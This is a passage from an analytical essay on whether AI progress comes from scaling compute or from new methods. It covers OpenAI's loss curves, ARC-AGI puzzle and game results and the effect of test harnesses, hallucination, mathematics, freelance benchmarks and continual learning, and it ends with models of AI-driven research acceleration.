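The same result also supports people who expect a few large breakthroughs. Before 2017, nobody could have matched the transformer's advantage by using a few times more chips. If AGI needs another change of that size, compute would multiply the value of the new idea without producing it.

These conclusions depend on extrapolating far beyond the experiment, whose largest models were thousands of times smaller than today's. A modest error in the estimate of how quickly LSTMs improve with scale would change the 352-fold figure a lot. The two large changes still accounted for most of the gain when Gundlach and colleagues varied the gap between the two architectures' scaling rates by 25%. But hardly anyone has tried to find the best settings for scaling LSTMs, and better ones might narrow the gap. The study also ends in 2023 and leaves out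 reinforcement learning, which became much more important soon afterwards.

If it is right, a shortage of compute would slow the discovery of ideas as well as their use. A method that helps only in large models looks unremarkable in a small experiment, and might even look worse than the method it should replace. The researcher Tom Davidson similarly writes in *Updates from METR report* (2026) that algorithmic progress might become much slower if training runs stopped growing. He also sees some evidence against this, because METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, thinks there are no foreseeable bottlenecks.

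### The break in OpenAI's losses

More recent evidence comes from OpenAI, which in November 2026 published the loss of 13 base models, meaning models that have been pretrained but not post-trained. It measured them all on the same test set, taken from its own code.

METR fitted two straight lines to the results. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham report that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until a break in February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, which is about seven times as fast. Under standard scaling laws, one would expect a slowdown.

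Progress was uneven, which the earlier line doesn't show. Between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the loss fell by about 0.08, more than the line falls in three years. The loss then barely changed for almost three years, until after GPT-5.2. Mowshowitz concludes that OpenAI's progress during that time came almost entirely from post-training and reasoning. The main exception was GPT-4.5, which was a larger model.

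One possible explanation for the break is that OpenAI was catching up. In *gw's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) says OpenAI is widely thought to have failed to scale up pretraining for two years. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described the model code-named Spud, from about March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. In gw's account, the company fixed its pretraining problems, applied two years of ordinary research, and then used a stock of chips that had grown in the meantime. gw does not claim to be certain of this, but thinks any other explanation has to improve on it.

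If so, the steep line is temporary. From GPT-4's release in March 2023 to November 2026, the loss fell from 0.91 to 0.76 or lower, an average of at least 0.04 a year. That is about twice the rate before the break and a quarter of the rate after it. Catching up would involve both compute and methods, so the break by itself supports neither side. It is evidence against the idea that pretraining had no room left to improve.

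Some of the shape could also come from how OpenAI measured the loss. Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the chart may not correct for a tokenizer change between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. A tokenizer that splits text into fewer, longer tokens raises the average loss per token. For example, if two equally good models both have a total loss of 910 on a file, the average is 0.91 when the file is split into 1,000 tokens and 0.96 when it is split into 950.

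If uncorrected, such a change would make GPT-4o and its successors look worse relative to GPT-4 than they were. It could explain part of the apparent standstill, but not a break nearly two years later, unless OpenAI changed its tokenizer again.

OpenAI also acknowledges that its test set is small. Toby Ord worries that the shape of the graph is an artefact of measurement, which Mowshowitz doubts but does not rule out. All the models had to predict the same code, so an unusually easy or difficult sample would probably have affected all of them. The small test set is therefore more likely to distort the size of the break than to create it.

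Using code is a more serious weakness, because newer models train with more emphasis on code and may improve faster on it than on other text. Ivanov's results for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, offer some reassurance. Ivanov measured losses on web pages, code and miscellaneous text, all published after the models' training data ended. The three sets of losses were strongly correlated, and the analysis gave nearly the same results whichever set it used. OpenAI could settle the question for its own models by publishing their losses on other kinds of text.

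Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a measure of general capability, shows no speed-up to match the one in loss. On 5 December, three METR researchers suggested that this is because models differ in how well they use additional output tokens. Loss measures how well a model predicts one token at a time, whereas a benchmark may let it write thousands before answering. Two models could therefore have very different losses and similar scores if the one with the higher loss made better use of the extra tokens. METR presents this as a hypothesis, in a note that has had less review than its usual reports.

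If the hypothesis is correct, the seven-fold acceleration overstates how much faster models are approaching AGI. A developer would have to improve both the base model and its ability to reason at length, and progress on one would not guarantee progress on the other.

### Progress that the loss does not measure

The loss separates pretraining from everything after it. This split differs from the one between compute and algorithms, and combining the two splits gives six sources of progress.

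| Stage | More of the same | Better methods |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Larger models, more data and compute | New architectures, cleaner data, better training schedules |
| Post-training | More reinforcement learning | Learning to reason, better practice tasks |
| Using the finished model | Longer reasoning | Better harnesses |

In this table, the strict reading of "scaling alone" relies on the top left entry, the broad reading on the whole "more of the same" column, and the loose reading on both columns.

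o3 scores 22 points higher than GPT-4o on Anthropic's version of the ECI at almost the same loss, which shows how much progress can happen outside pretraining. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of this gain to reinforcement learning.

Comparing GPT-4.5 with GPT-4o gives a rough estimate of how much pretraining progress the same 22-point gain would have required. GPT-4.5 scored 10 points higher, and its loss was 0.028 lower. At that ratio, a 22-point gain would require loss to fall by about 0.06, which would take nearly three years at OpenAI's rate of progress before 2026. One pair of models is weak evidence for this ratio, especially since their post-training may have differed too. Gundlach and colleagues cite another estimate, by Anson Ho and a colleague, that moving from conventional to reasoning models was equivalent to using ten times more pretraining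 compute.

The gain counts against the strict reading, as the first section explained. Whether it supports the broad reading depends on how much of the gain came from discovering how to train models to reason, and how much came from the compute developers then used for that training. The timing of the speed-up gives some indication of the split.

Epoch AI, the research organisation that compiles the ECI, looked for acceleration in four measures of capability in *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (Epoch AI, 2026). It fitted eight kinds of curve to earlier results and checked how well each predicted later ones, mainly over the next six months. Progress on three of the measures had clearly accelerated compared with a single straight line from 2023 onward. The best overall description used one line for non-reasoning models and another for reasoning models, which started higher and rose two to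 three times as fast.

The three measures that showed acceleration were the ECI, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and METR's time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete half the time. All three rely heavily on programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answers and reinforcement learning works well. The fourth measure, WeirdML, gives models five attempts to submit working code without outside tools. It showed no acceleration, but Epoch AI had only about a year of results from before reasoning models, too little to detect a small acceleration.

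One would expect a new idea to raise the starting point, and to steepen the line if it then gave developers something new to scale. But reasoning, heavier reinforcement learning and more computation per answer all arrived within a few months of one another, so Epoch AI cannot tell which of them caused the change.

The 2024 acceleration in AI progress happened at OpenAI, according to *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a series of posts that began that year. Anthropic's models kept improving at their old rate until late 2025, when that rate roughly doubled. nostalgebraist suggests that Anthropic's speedup may have come from the same change, large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning, reaching the company later.

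If the same method sped up progress at two companies more than a year apart, that would be good evidence that methods matter, because growth in the industry's supply of chips does not explain why one company sped up so much later than the other. It would also suggest that each company gets such a speed-up only once, since neither has sped up twice. However, few scores are publicly known, and other changes at Anthropic in late 2025, including greater use of AI in its own research, could have produced a similar speed-up.

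By Ivanov's estimate from the second section, open-weight models gained 6.9 ECI points a year at a fixed loss. That is 52% of the 13.3 points a year that the best of them gained overall, with a 95% confidence interval of 35% to 75%. One could therefore credit about half of the progress to post-training and other changes that don't affect the loss, and the rest to better pretraining.

Under the strict reading, scaling explains at most the half of the progress that came with better pretraining, because better architectures and cleaner data also lower the loss. If compute produced half of the fall in loss, scaling in this sense would account for only about a quarter of the progress. Under the broad reading, more reinforcement learning and longer reasoning would also count as scaling, but Ivanov's data do not show how much of the 6.9 points came from doing more of each and how much from better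 methods.

Ivanov warns that the result may not apply to the most advanced closed models. Open-weight developers can copy techniques that leading laboratories have discovered, and some can train on the answers of stronger models. This probably makes post-training more productive for them than for a company that has nobody to copy. Limiting the analysis to models from one laboratory also changed the estimate more than Ivanov's other checks did, although 52% stayed within the error bars each time.

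Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, find it plausible that post-training alone could turn today's base models into superhuman AI researchers relatively efficiently. This would support the broad reading if it took only more reinforcement learning with known methods, but they do not separate that case from one in which the methods themselves improve. They also consider it unclear how far post-training can progress without better base models.

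### Anthropic's compute and its algorithms

Kaplan, whose 2020 paper did much to start the race for scale, wrote in December 2026 that algorithmic progress had accounted for most of the growth in model capabilities in recent years. He gave a figure of 10²⁶ operations for most of that year's Claude models and said that public estimates of their compute had typically been too high.

A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP used about 170 times as much compute as Chinchilla's in 2022. If efficiency improved sixfold a year over the four and a half years in between, better methods contributed a factor of about 3,200, or roughly 60% of the combined gain on a log scale. If it improved 2.83-fold a year, they contributed a factor of only 108, slightly less than compute. On this rough calculation, Kaplan's description fits the newer estimate but not the older one. For models trained with much less than 10²⁶ FLOP,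 methods would account for a larger share under both estimates.

The comparison is between different companies and treats the factors as independent. If Gundlach and colleagues are right, some of Anthropic's methods are valuable only because the company can run them at 10²⁶ operations. Kaplan knows far more than outsiders about what Anthropic changed, but his statement gives only a direction, not a measured share.

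If outside researchers believed that a model took 5 × 10²⁶ operations when it really took 10²⁶, they would credit a fivefold increase in compute that never happened and underestimate the model's methods by the same factor. Correcting such overestimates would therefore attribute more of the progress to algorithms and less to compute, at least for Anthropic's models.

Chips still matter. Kaplan calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. The operation count for a final training run excludes the experiments that led to its recipe. A company could keep its flagship model's training run at 10²⁶ operations for two years, spend ten times as much on experiments, and report that all of its progress came from algorithms, even though money and chips would have produced that progress indirectly.

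Such spending supports a looser optimism about scale, in which a laboratory could buy new methods by running more experiments, but not the strict reading, in which the recipe stays the same. It is less certain that enough experiments can produce every method needed. Greenblatt's formula from the first section assumes that research advances smoothly and that more compute always yields more progress, so it cannot represent a problem that nobody knows how to approach.

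Kaplan also published Anthropic's loss curve, which falls over time as OpenAI's does. The values are not directly comparable because loss depends on the tokenizer and the test data. If both companies measured loss on the same text, per character instead of per token, outsiders could see whether OpenAI's standstill between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 was a general limit of pretraining or a problem specific to OpenAI.

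### The measurements that are missing

The most useful missing figure is the pretraining compute of each of OpenAI's 13 models, which Raschka wanted to see plotted against their losses. Between GPT-4o and the model that began to produce major mathematical results, the loss fell by 16%, from about 0.904 to 0.76. The compute figures matter because scaling laws differ on whether more compute alone could produce a drop this large. Under Kaplan's 2020 law, in which ten times the compute cuts the loss by about 11%, it would take about 30 times as much compute. Under Hoffmann's original constants, only about 13% of Chinchilla's loss is above the minimum that scaling can approach, so no amount of compute could cut that loss by 16%.

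Neither law describes OpenAI's code exactly, so these results show only how much the answer depends on the choice of law. If the newer model used 30 times GPT-4o's compute and OpenAI's own scaling curve predicted the fall, the strict reading would explain this part of progress well. If it used only three times as much, better methods must have produced most of the fall. OpenAI presumably knows the answer, since laboratories fit such curves before they commit to a large run.

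Testing the broad reading would also require laboratories to publish how much compute went into reinforcement learning and how long each model reasoned during its tests. Outsiders could then check whether o3 improved on o1 by about as much as the extra compute predicted. A larger gain would point to improvements in the method.

Even with complete figures for past models, it would be hard to separate the effects of compute and new ideas, because developers usually change the training recipe and the amount of compute together. A direct test would be to train models with an old recipe and a new one, each at two scales. The scores below are invented.

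| | 10²⁴ operations | 10²⁶ operations |
|---|---|---|
| Old recipe | 100 | 120 |
| New recipe | 105 | 140 |

More compute alone adds 20 points, the new recipe alone adds 5, and both together add 40. The extra 15 points appear only when the two are combined, so any division of them between compute and the recipe is a convention. A supporter of scaling can truthfully say that compute added 35 points to the new recipe, and a critic can truthfully say that the new recipe added 20 points at full scale.

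Only the old recipe's row matters for "scaling alone". If a 2023 recipe given 2026 compute kept improving almost as fast as the frontier, that would strongly support the strict reading. The broad reading needs the same test with a late-2024 recipe that already includes reinforcement learning for reasoning. The loose reading allows the recipe to change, so no such test can refute it.

Gundlach and colleagues ran a version of this experiment with very small models. A laboratory would be reluctant to do a frontier-sized run with methods it has already replaced, but it could learn a good deal from runs of 10²³ and 10²⁴ operations, which together would use about 1% as much compute as a run of 10²⁶.

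## What closed the gaps that were said to need a breakthrough

Models can now do several things that researchers once thought existing methods would never manage. These cases are small tests of the views in the previous sections. If a gap closed just because the model got bigger, that supports the strict reading of "scaling alone". If developers needed a new training method, the people who predicted a bottleneck were right that something was missing, even if it was found sooner than they expected. Sometimes the model already had the ability, but a poor harness kept it from showing.

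Outsiders can measure the effect of a harness by running the same model in a different one, but they can't measure the effect of training this way because developers seldom publish everything they changed. The harness may therefore look more important than it is.

### Puzzles with a new rule each time

The longest record comes from ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles that the AI researcher François Chollet published in 2019 to measure how well a system handles problems it could not prepare for. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) describes the format. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of small coloured grids, typically three, and one rule turns the first grid of every pair into the second. The solver gets two attempts to apply that rule to a new grid. The rule might be to fill every closed shape with colour in one puzzle and to copy the largest object in the next. The puzzles require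 only background knowledge that a young child has, such as how to count and recognise objects. Two people who tried the hidden puzzles of the first version scored 97% and 98%.

Pretrained models grew enormously after 2019 but barely improved at these puzzles. GPT-4.5 scored only about 10%, according to The Decoder's *François Chollet on the end of scaling*. Chollet argues that pretraining gives a model skills for familiar problems, and that a bigger model just has more of these skills. If a puzzle needs a rule the model has never seen, none of them fit, and a model that cannot adapt while it answers cannot build a new one.

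Reasoning models can suggest a rule, check it against the examples and try another if it fails. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% on the first version of ARC-AGI, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024). Because o3's pretraining loss was almost the same as GPT-4o's, most of the improvement over GPT-4o came from reinforcement learning for reasoning and the test-time compute that this training taught the model to use.

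So Chollet was right that larger pretrained models would not be enough. He and his colleagues now rank the invention and scaling of long reasoning alongside those of the transformer. Khoja and Hiscott rank this advance one grade lower, as their example of a "standard breakthrough". Forecasters can therefore count different numbers of paradigm shifts in the same history.

Some tiny networks also beat GPT-4.5. One with 76,000 parameters and no pretraining, trained on one puzzle at a time, solved 20% of the first version. Another with 7 million parameters solved 45%. These networks can do little else, but their results suggest that the puzzles did not require a large network.

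In early 2025 ARC Prize released a harder second version, whose puzzles make solvers combine several concepts. GPT-4.5 scored 0% and o3 at most 2%. By June 2026 Claude Fable 5 had reached 89.2%, and in November GPT-6.2 reached 95.8%, according to ARC Prize's *Results*. These later systems still work by long reasoning, so the second gap seems to have closed through improvements to a known method. Harnesses also helped. In late 2025 Poetiq built one that repeatedly refined Gemini 3 Pro's answers, which raised its score from 31% to 54% but increased the cost per puzzle from $0.81 to $31.

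In January 2026, Chollet and colleagues thought that engineering could close the remaining gap in accuracy, but that matching people's efficiency still needed "fundamental science and new ideas". ARC Prize's yearly contest gives some evidence about efficiency, because entries must run offline on limited hardware. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that the winning score on the second version of the benchmark rose from 24% in 2025 to 91% in 2026.

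*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry that scored 87% on the public leaderboard, running for twelve hours on four small graphics processors. Several agents wrote and tested programs for each puzzle, and another agent revised their answers. To fit the open-source model onto the hardware, Frieder removed some of its parts and stored many of the remaining parameters in only three bits each. Frieder credits the result to many such choices rather than to any single component. If the other top entries are similar, engineering also closed much of the efficiency gap within a year.

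### Games without instructions

The third version, which opened on 25 March 2026, consists of games. A player sees a 64 by 64 grid of coloured cells and a list of possible moves, but isn't told the rules or the goal. The player has to discover what the moves do and what counts as winning, then use that knowledge on harder levels. The score depends on efficiency as well as on winning, so aimless moves lower it.

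ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reported scores of 100% for people and 0.26% for frontier AI. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored highest among the leading models listed by The Decoder, at 0.37%. The human figure means that each game was beaten by at least one person, and most individuals would score much lower. OpenAI later estimated that the average tester scored 48% on the public games.

That spring, ARC Prize reviewed 160 replays to find out why GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 failed. According to its analysis, *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, the models often identified what a move did but could not work out how the game as a whole worked. They also misidentified new games as old ones such as Tetris. In one case, Opus 4.7 cleared the first level in 37 moves with a wrong theory of what a click did. The second level required the real rule, but the model kept applying its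 theory and never recovered.

Part of the gap on ARC-AGI-3 came from the test harness. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that ARC Prize's standard harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move. GPT-5.6 Sol could see its past moves and short notes about them, but not the plans behind them, and the oldest moves were deleted once the history grew too long. OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarized the older history instead of deleting it. On the public games, the same model's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote a sixth as much text.

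Other teams got even more out of existing models. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, had models write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what had happened in the game, and use it to plan. Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 together reached 99% on the public games. That score overstates what a single attempt would achieve, because the team used the second model to rerun games that had gone badly and kept the better score.

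In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with one that preserved its reasoning state. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, had scored 7.8% with the standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including TNW's own, compared the 99.9% with the 7.8% as if the two tests had been the same. The new model gained 55 points with the standard harness, and the better harness added another 37, so TNW's title gives the harness too much credit.

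The results also show that reasoning partly substitutes for memory. With the standard harness, Astra scored 17.5% at low reasoning effort and 62.7% at the maximum. With its reasoning state preserved, it scored 96.7% even with reasoning effort set to none. Without its earlier plans, a model has to work out much of the game again before every move, which takes a lot of reasoning.

The table gives scores as of late 2026, mostly from Faisal. The second figure for Claude Fable 5.2 comes from ARC Prize, which does not name the harness, but the score is too high to have come from the standard one.

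| Model | Standard harness | Developer's settings, which preserve reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (October) | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (November) | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November) | 70.3% | 100% |

Which model leads depends on the harness. Claude Fable 5.2 leads by 11 points when the model has to decide what to write down, and GPT-6.2 Astra leads slightly when the harness keeps everything.

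Models that solve the older puzzles can still fail at the games. Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small scored 96.5% on the first version of the puzzles and 81.7% on the second, but only 2.6% on the games. Claude Sonnet 5.5 matched it on the first version and scored 2 points higher on the second, but reached 72.4% on the games. The October release of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 94.5%, 78.1% and 5.8%. Different harnesses may explain some of this. But the puzzles present all the evidence at once, while a player of the games has to find it, and this seems to be a separate ability. A small improvement in that ability may also produce a sudden jump in the score. ARC Prize observed that once a leading model understands how a game works, it usually plays about as efficiently as people do.

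### What Chollet and ARC Prize concluded

In 2025 Chollet thought the next step would be a system that works like a programmer. According to The Decoder, a neural network would suggest promising building blocks, a symbolic search would assemble them into a program, and the system would add useful new pieces to a growing library. In January 2026 Chollet and colleagues still wrote that AGI needed new ideas, such as a way to separate reasoning from knowledge. They thought models could reason well only in fields their training data covered.

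GPT-6 Astra's results fit the first view better than the second. When ARC Prize let it run code, Astra wrote a small set of tools for each game. In a maze with guards, it began with a pathfinding program, added others for combat and moving patrols, and checked their predictions against what happened. This resembles Chollet's programmer, except that a language model did the symbolic part by writing ordinary code. The games are designed to need almost no knowledge, so the results support the claim about knowledge less well, unless Astra had gained that knowledge by practicing on many similar games.

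Chollet argued against specially built harnesses at the launch, but by July he accepted developers' own settings if they reported those settings and the cost, according to The Decoder. ARC Prize now publishes scores for both the standard harness and developers' own settings, but still thinks a future AGI should be able to beat the games with the standard harness.

ARC Prize called Astra a "step-function change" but not AGI, and its co-founder Mike Knoop said there was not enough evidence to call it AGI. ARC Prize had already said when the benchmark launched, with every model still near zero, that a perfect score would not prove AGI, so it was not raising its standard in response to Astra's success. It also acknowledged that it had wrongly expected AI to need many more moves than people even after learning to win. Astra needed 52% fewer moves per level than people on average.

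Other tests support ARC Prize's caution. TNW reports that Astra scored 61 on a broad index of knowledge and reasoning by the testing company Artificial Analysis, the same as the model it replaced. ARC Prize plans a fourth version of its own test for early 2027, which will test whether AI can invent new ideas.

### Hallucination

Hendrycks and colleagues took points off GPT-5 for stating false facts, and Hassabis has said that one of the missing pieces is knowing when an answer is uncertain. Khoja and Hiscott expected ordinary research to solve the problem.

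Reported hallucination rates differ widely between tests. On OpenAI's internal test, the rate fell from 12.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 4.2% for GPT-6 Astra, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. Two Stanford researchers complained that OpenAI did not even publish the number of questions in the test. TNW reports that Artificial Analysis found a fall from 92% to 51% on its own test.

The second rate is so much higher partly because it covers only the questions that a model failed to answer correctly, and measures how often the model gave a wrong answer instead of admitting that it didn't know. A model that answers 90 of 100 questions correctly, gets five wrong and declines the other five has a rate of 50%, even though it got only 5% of all the questions wrong.

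Both tests show a large improvement between two models released a few months apart. OpenAI has not said what caused it, but penalizing wrong answers, a known method, could have contributed. If a grader gives one point for a correct answer and nothing otherwise, a model should always guess, even with only a 10% chance of being right. If a wrong answer loses a point, the model should guess only when it is more than 50% sure. Developers can change the rewards in this way without a breakthrough. So far the evidence supports Khoja and Hiscott, though a model that makes up answers to half the questions it can't answer still has a serious weakness.

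### Vision and physical intuition

Khoja and Hiscott use an engineer's test to show that poor vision can look like poor reasoning. The engineer enlarged some ARC puzzles without changing their logic. People would hardly notice the difference, but the models' scores dropped sharply.

Models have since become much better at reading complicated images. GPT-6 Astra found the right item on a crowded computer screen 93% of the time, against 77% for GPT-5.6 Sol. On a test of transcribing printed string quartets, the score rose from 0.19 to 0.84, where 1 is perfect. Part of this improvement may come from the targeted training for professional work that OpenAI mentions, but OpenAI does not separate the effect of that training from the effect of a better base model. The ARC-AGI-3 scores are weak evidence about vision, because the models received each frame as text.

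In October 2025 the best models could barely tell a physically possible video from an impossible one, and LeCun expects language models to remain poor at physical intuition. The nearest recent evidence comes from a preview of a robotics benchmark that tests how well language models understand, plan and act in the real world. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 79 and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 75, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). These scores do not show that LeCun is wrong, because a model can plan a robot's task sensibly from what it has read without being able to predict how a stack of plates will fall.

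### Original mathematics

Around the time of GPT-3, sceptics expected little from language models' abstract reasoning. In 2026, models produced new mathematics at the highest level. GPT-5.6 Sol solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing problem about networks. The mathematician Levent Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, which had been the most famous open problem about prime numbers. OpenAI produced a proof about the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move.

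GPT-6 Astra's work on prime numbers shows how a model can build on people's work. Mathematicians believe that infinitely many pairs of primes are 2 apart, but nobody has proved it. For over a decade, the best result was that infinitely many pairs are at most 246 apart. Julia Stadlmann lowered that bound to 240, and then it fell to 186 with Astra's help, according to OpenAI. Astra also improved a bound on unusually large gaps between primes, part of which had stood for more than 80 years.

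No single change accounts for all this progress. Reinforcement learning works well in mathematics, and long proofs need long reasoning. Better pretraining probably mattered too, since Pachocki links the first major results to a particular level of loss. The case that lower loss helped is stronger here than for any other gap in this section.

The proofs also fit the January 2026 view of Chollet and colleagues quite well. They thought AI could reliably automate a field, with no new science, if the training data covered it and a system could check the results. Mathematics meets both conditions. They also wrote that machines capable of "paradigm-shifting innovation" belonged to science fiction. The proofs solve problems that people had already stated, so they don't refute this claim or Zahavy's claim that language models cannot propose a new kind of explanation. Both claims are much narrower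 than the old doubt that language models could reason at all.

### Paid freelance work

The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, measures how often AI agents complete real paid freelance projects at least as well as a professional. The best agent at the time succeeded on 2.5% of them. Thirteen months later, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3%, according to Anthropic's announcement of the model, and Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra each scored about 21%.

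A rise this steep does not need a sudden breakthrough, because errors accumulate over a project. If every project had 20 steps and one serious mistake ruined the whole project, raising an agent's reliability per step from 83% to 96% would raise the share of projects it completes from about 2.5% to about 44%.

The gains are also uneven. In the tests TNW describes, GPT-6 Astra was better than its predecessor at long office tasks but worse on a set of tasks weighted by economic value. A model that could beat nearly every ARC game still failed almost four-fifths of the freelance projects. A client's wishes are vaguer than the goal of a game, and a project usually needs several skills at once.

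### Continual learning

Khoja and Hiscott expected only one gap to need a breakthrough, continual learning. Developers have since made the gap matter less by giving models various kinds of external memory:

- A system can summarise a conversation that has become too long. OpenAI admits that each summary can lose details, such as why an earlier fix failed.
- In Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, GPT-6 Astra can keep notes from one context to the next and search the earlier contexts for anything the notes left out. This was an experimental feature when the model came out.
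- Frieder's agents keep files of rules they have confirmed, rules they have ruled out, and scripts they can reuse. They scored 76% on the public leaderboard for the ARC games, with no training on the test games.
- Alexis Fox and co-authors won ARC Prize's 2026 award for the best paper by giving a model a complete record of what it had seen and done, which it could search with code.

Models have also become better at using very long contexts. On a test with texts of about half a million to a million tokens, GPT-6 Astra scored 96%, against 74% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

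Unlike these methods, test-time training changes the model's parameters. It produced the winning entries in ARC Prize's 2024 and 2025 contests, which adjusted their parameters using the examples in each new puzzle. This is learning after release, but each puzzle comes with a few clean examples and their correct answers, and the result has to work only for that puzzle. An AI office assistant would have to learn from messy experience, often without knowing the right answer, and keep all its other abilities.

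Whether preserved context counts as learning depends on the definition. ARC Prize describes carrying lessons from one level to the next as continual learning, and Astra does this more efficiently than the median person. Astra learns within a game if systems are judged by their behaviour, as Burnell and colleagues judge them. The essay *Continual Learning* sets a higher standard, under which a model that only rereads its notes has not learned. It argues that learning from an experience, unlike storing it, means refining one's internal representations and applying the lesson to new kinds of task.

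This disagreement is substantive because notes can hold only what a model can express in text or code. A new accountant can write down which customers always pay late, but a radiologist who has seen 10,000 scans could not write down everything that makes them better than a beginner. A model with only the radiologist's notes would start each day better informed than a beginner but without the rest of the radiologist's skill.

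A job also lasts much longer than a game. If a context holds about a week of work, as Todd estimated in early 2026, a year's experience has to be compressed about fiftyfold or stored in an archive, from which the model must then retrieve the relevant parts. Notes also preserve mistakes. In the game where Opus 4.7 misunderstood the click, it needed to recognize that an earlier success had been luck. A notebook would not have helped, because the model would have written down the wrong theory and relied on it on the next level.

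Better harnesses may still solve more of the problem than this suggests. The tools Astra wrote for its games stored skills as well as facts, and a model could build up a library of such tools over years. That would work well for tasks such as finding a path through a maze, but less well for reading scans or judging a customer's mood, which are skills that people can't write as programs either.

A company could test this without settling how a system should learn. It could give an AI agent a job for six months and compare its improvement with that of a person who started on the same day. ARC's games are too short to measure improvement over months. Until there are results from such a job trial, Khoja and Hiscott's prediction that continual learning needs a breakthrough remains open.

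### How each gap closed

Outsiders cannot show that size alone closed any of these gaps, but they also cannot rule out that it contributed a lot in the newest models, because developers do not publish those models' sizes.

| Gap | Who pointed to it | State in late 2026 | What made the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC puzzles, first version | Chollet | Closed: from about 10% (GPT-4.5) to 75.7% in December 2024 and 98.5% in 2026 | A new training method together with test-time compute |
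| ARC puzzles, second version | Chollet | Nearly closed: 95.8% | Improved reasoning models, and much engineering in the contest entries |
| ARC games (third version) | ARC Prize | Closed with preserved reasoning; 81.2% at best with the standard harness | Better models and better harnesses, both with large effects |
| Hallucination | Hendrycks and colleagues, Hassabis | Much smaller, still open | Undisclosed changes between models |
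| Visual reasoning | Khoja and Hiscott | Much smaller | Probably targeted training and better base models |
| Physical intuition | LeCun | Open | No clear evidence that it has closed |
| Original mathematics | Sceptics of GPT-3; Zahavy for new theories | Closed for many stated problems, open for new theories | Reinforcement learning, test-time compute and probably better pretraining |
| Paid freelance work | Mazeika and colleagues | 41.3%, up from 2.5% | Many improvements at once, in unknown shares |
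| Continual learning | Hendrycks and colleagues, Hassabis, Khoja and Hiscott | Partly bypassed, still open | Harnesses and longer contexts |

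## Whether AI systems can remove the bottlenecks themselves

If AI systems can do AI research, a company can get new ideas by buying more chips to run those systems. People who expect bottlenecks usually picture human researchers removing them, but in this case compute would produce the breakthroughs. Someone who thinks AGI needs three more breakthroughs might then expect much the same future as someone who thinks it needs only more compute.

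AI already does part of this work. *When AI Builds AI*, by Toner, Beers and colleagues, describes how observers disagree about what this means. Some take it as a sign that full automation is coming, followed by rapid acceleration, while others see it as a mundane extension of the software that researchers have always used.

### How the loop works

In *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) consider what would happen if AI could replace any researcher who works at a computer while the supply of chips stayed constant. The AI researchers would improve AI software, meaning everything except hardware, including architectures, training data and harnesses. Better software would make them more capable and reduce the compute each one needs, so the same chips could run more of them and they would do more research the next month.

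The workforce could be large from the start. In a 2023 talk at Anthropic, Davidson gave a toy calculation in which the chips used to train such a system could run it 40 million steps per second. Even if it needed 1,000 steps to match one second of an expert's thinking, it would do the work of 40,000 people working around the clock. At the time, only hundreds of people were working on the leading models.

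Whether progress then keeps speeding up depends on how quickly improvements get harder to find. Davidson imagines a single AI researcher that writes three papers in three months, which together double the efficiency of its software. Two copies can now run on the same chips. If the next doubling takes four papers, the two copies finish in two months, so progress has sped up. If it takes eight, they need four months, and progress has slowed.

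The returns parameter r expresses this as one number. It is how many times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort, meaning all the research done so far:

software efficiency ∝ (cumulative research effort)^r

If r is 1, each doubling of efficiency takes twice as much work as the last, but there are also twice as many AI researchers to do it, so the pace stays the same. In general, each doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before. The table assumes the first doubling takes six months.

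| r | Work for each doubling, compared with the last | 1st doubling | 2nd | 3rd | 4th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.4 times | 6 months | 4.2 | 3.0 | 2.1 |
| 1 | 2 times | 6 months | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 0.5 | 4 times | 6 months | 12 | 24 | 48 |

Ideas get harder to find in every row. Critics often raise this against the feedback argument, but to refute the argument they would have to show that each doubling takes more than twice as much work as the last.

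The growth in the first row cannot continue forever, because it would fit infinitely many doublings into less than 21 months. Genewein and colleagues call such growth hyperbolic and expect frictions to turn it into an S-shaped curve long before that point, though nobody knows when those frictions would begin in AI research. An r above one therefore implies a burst of fast progress of unknown length. Even a short burst could matter a great deal if there are four bottlenecks in series, since doubling the speed of research halfway through cut the average wait in the earlier example from 6 years to 4.5.

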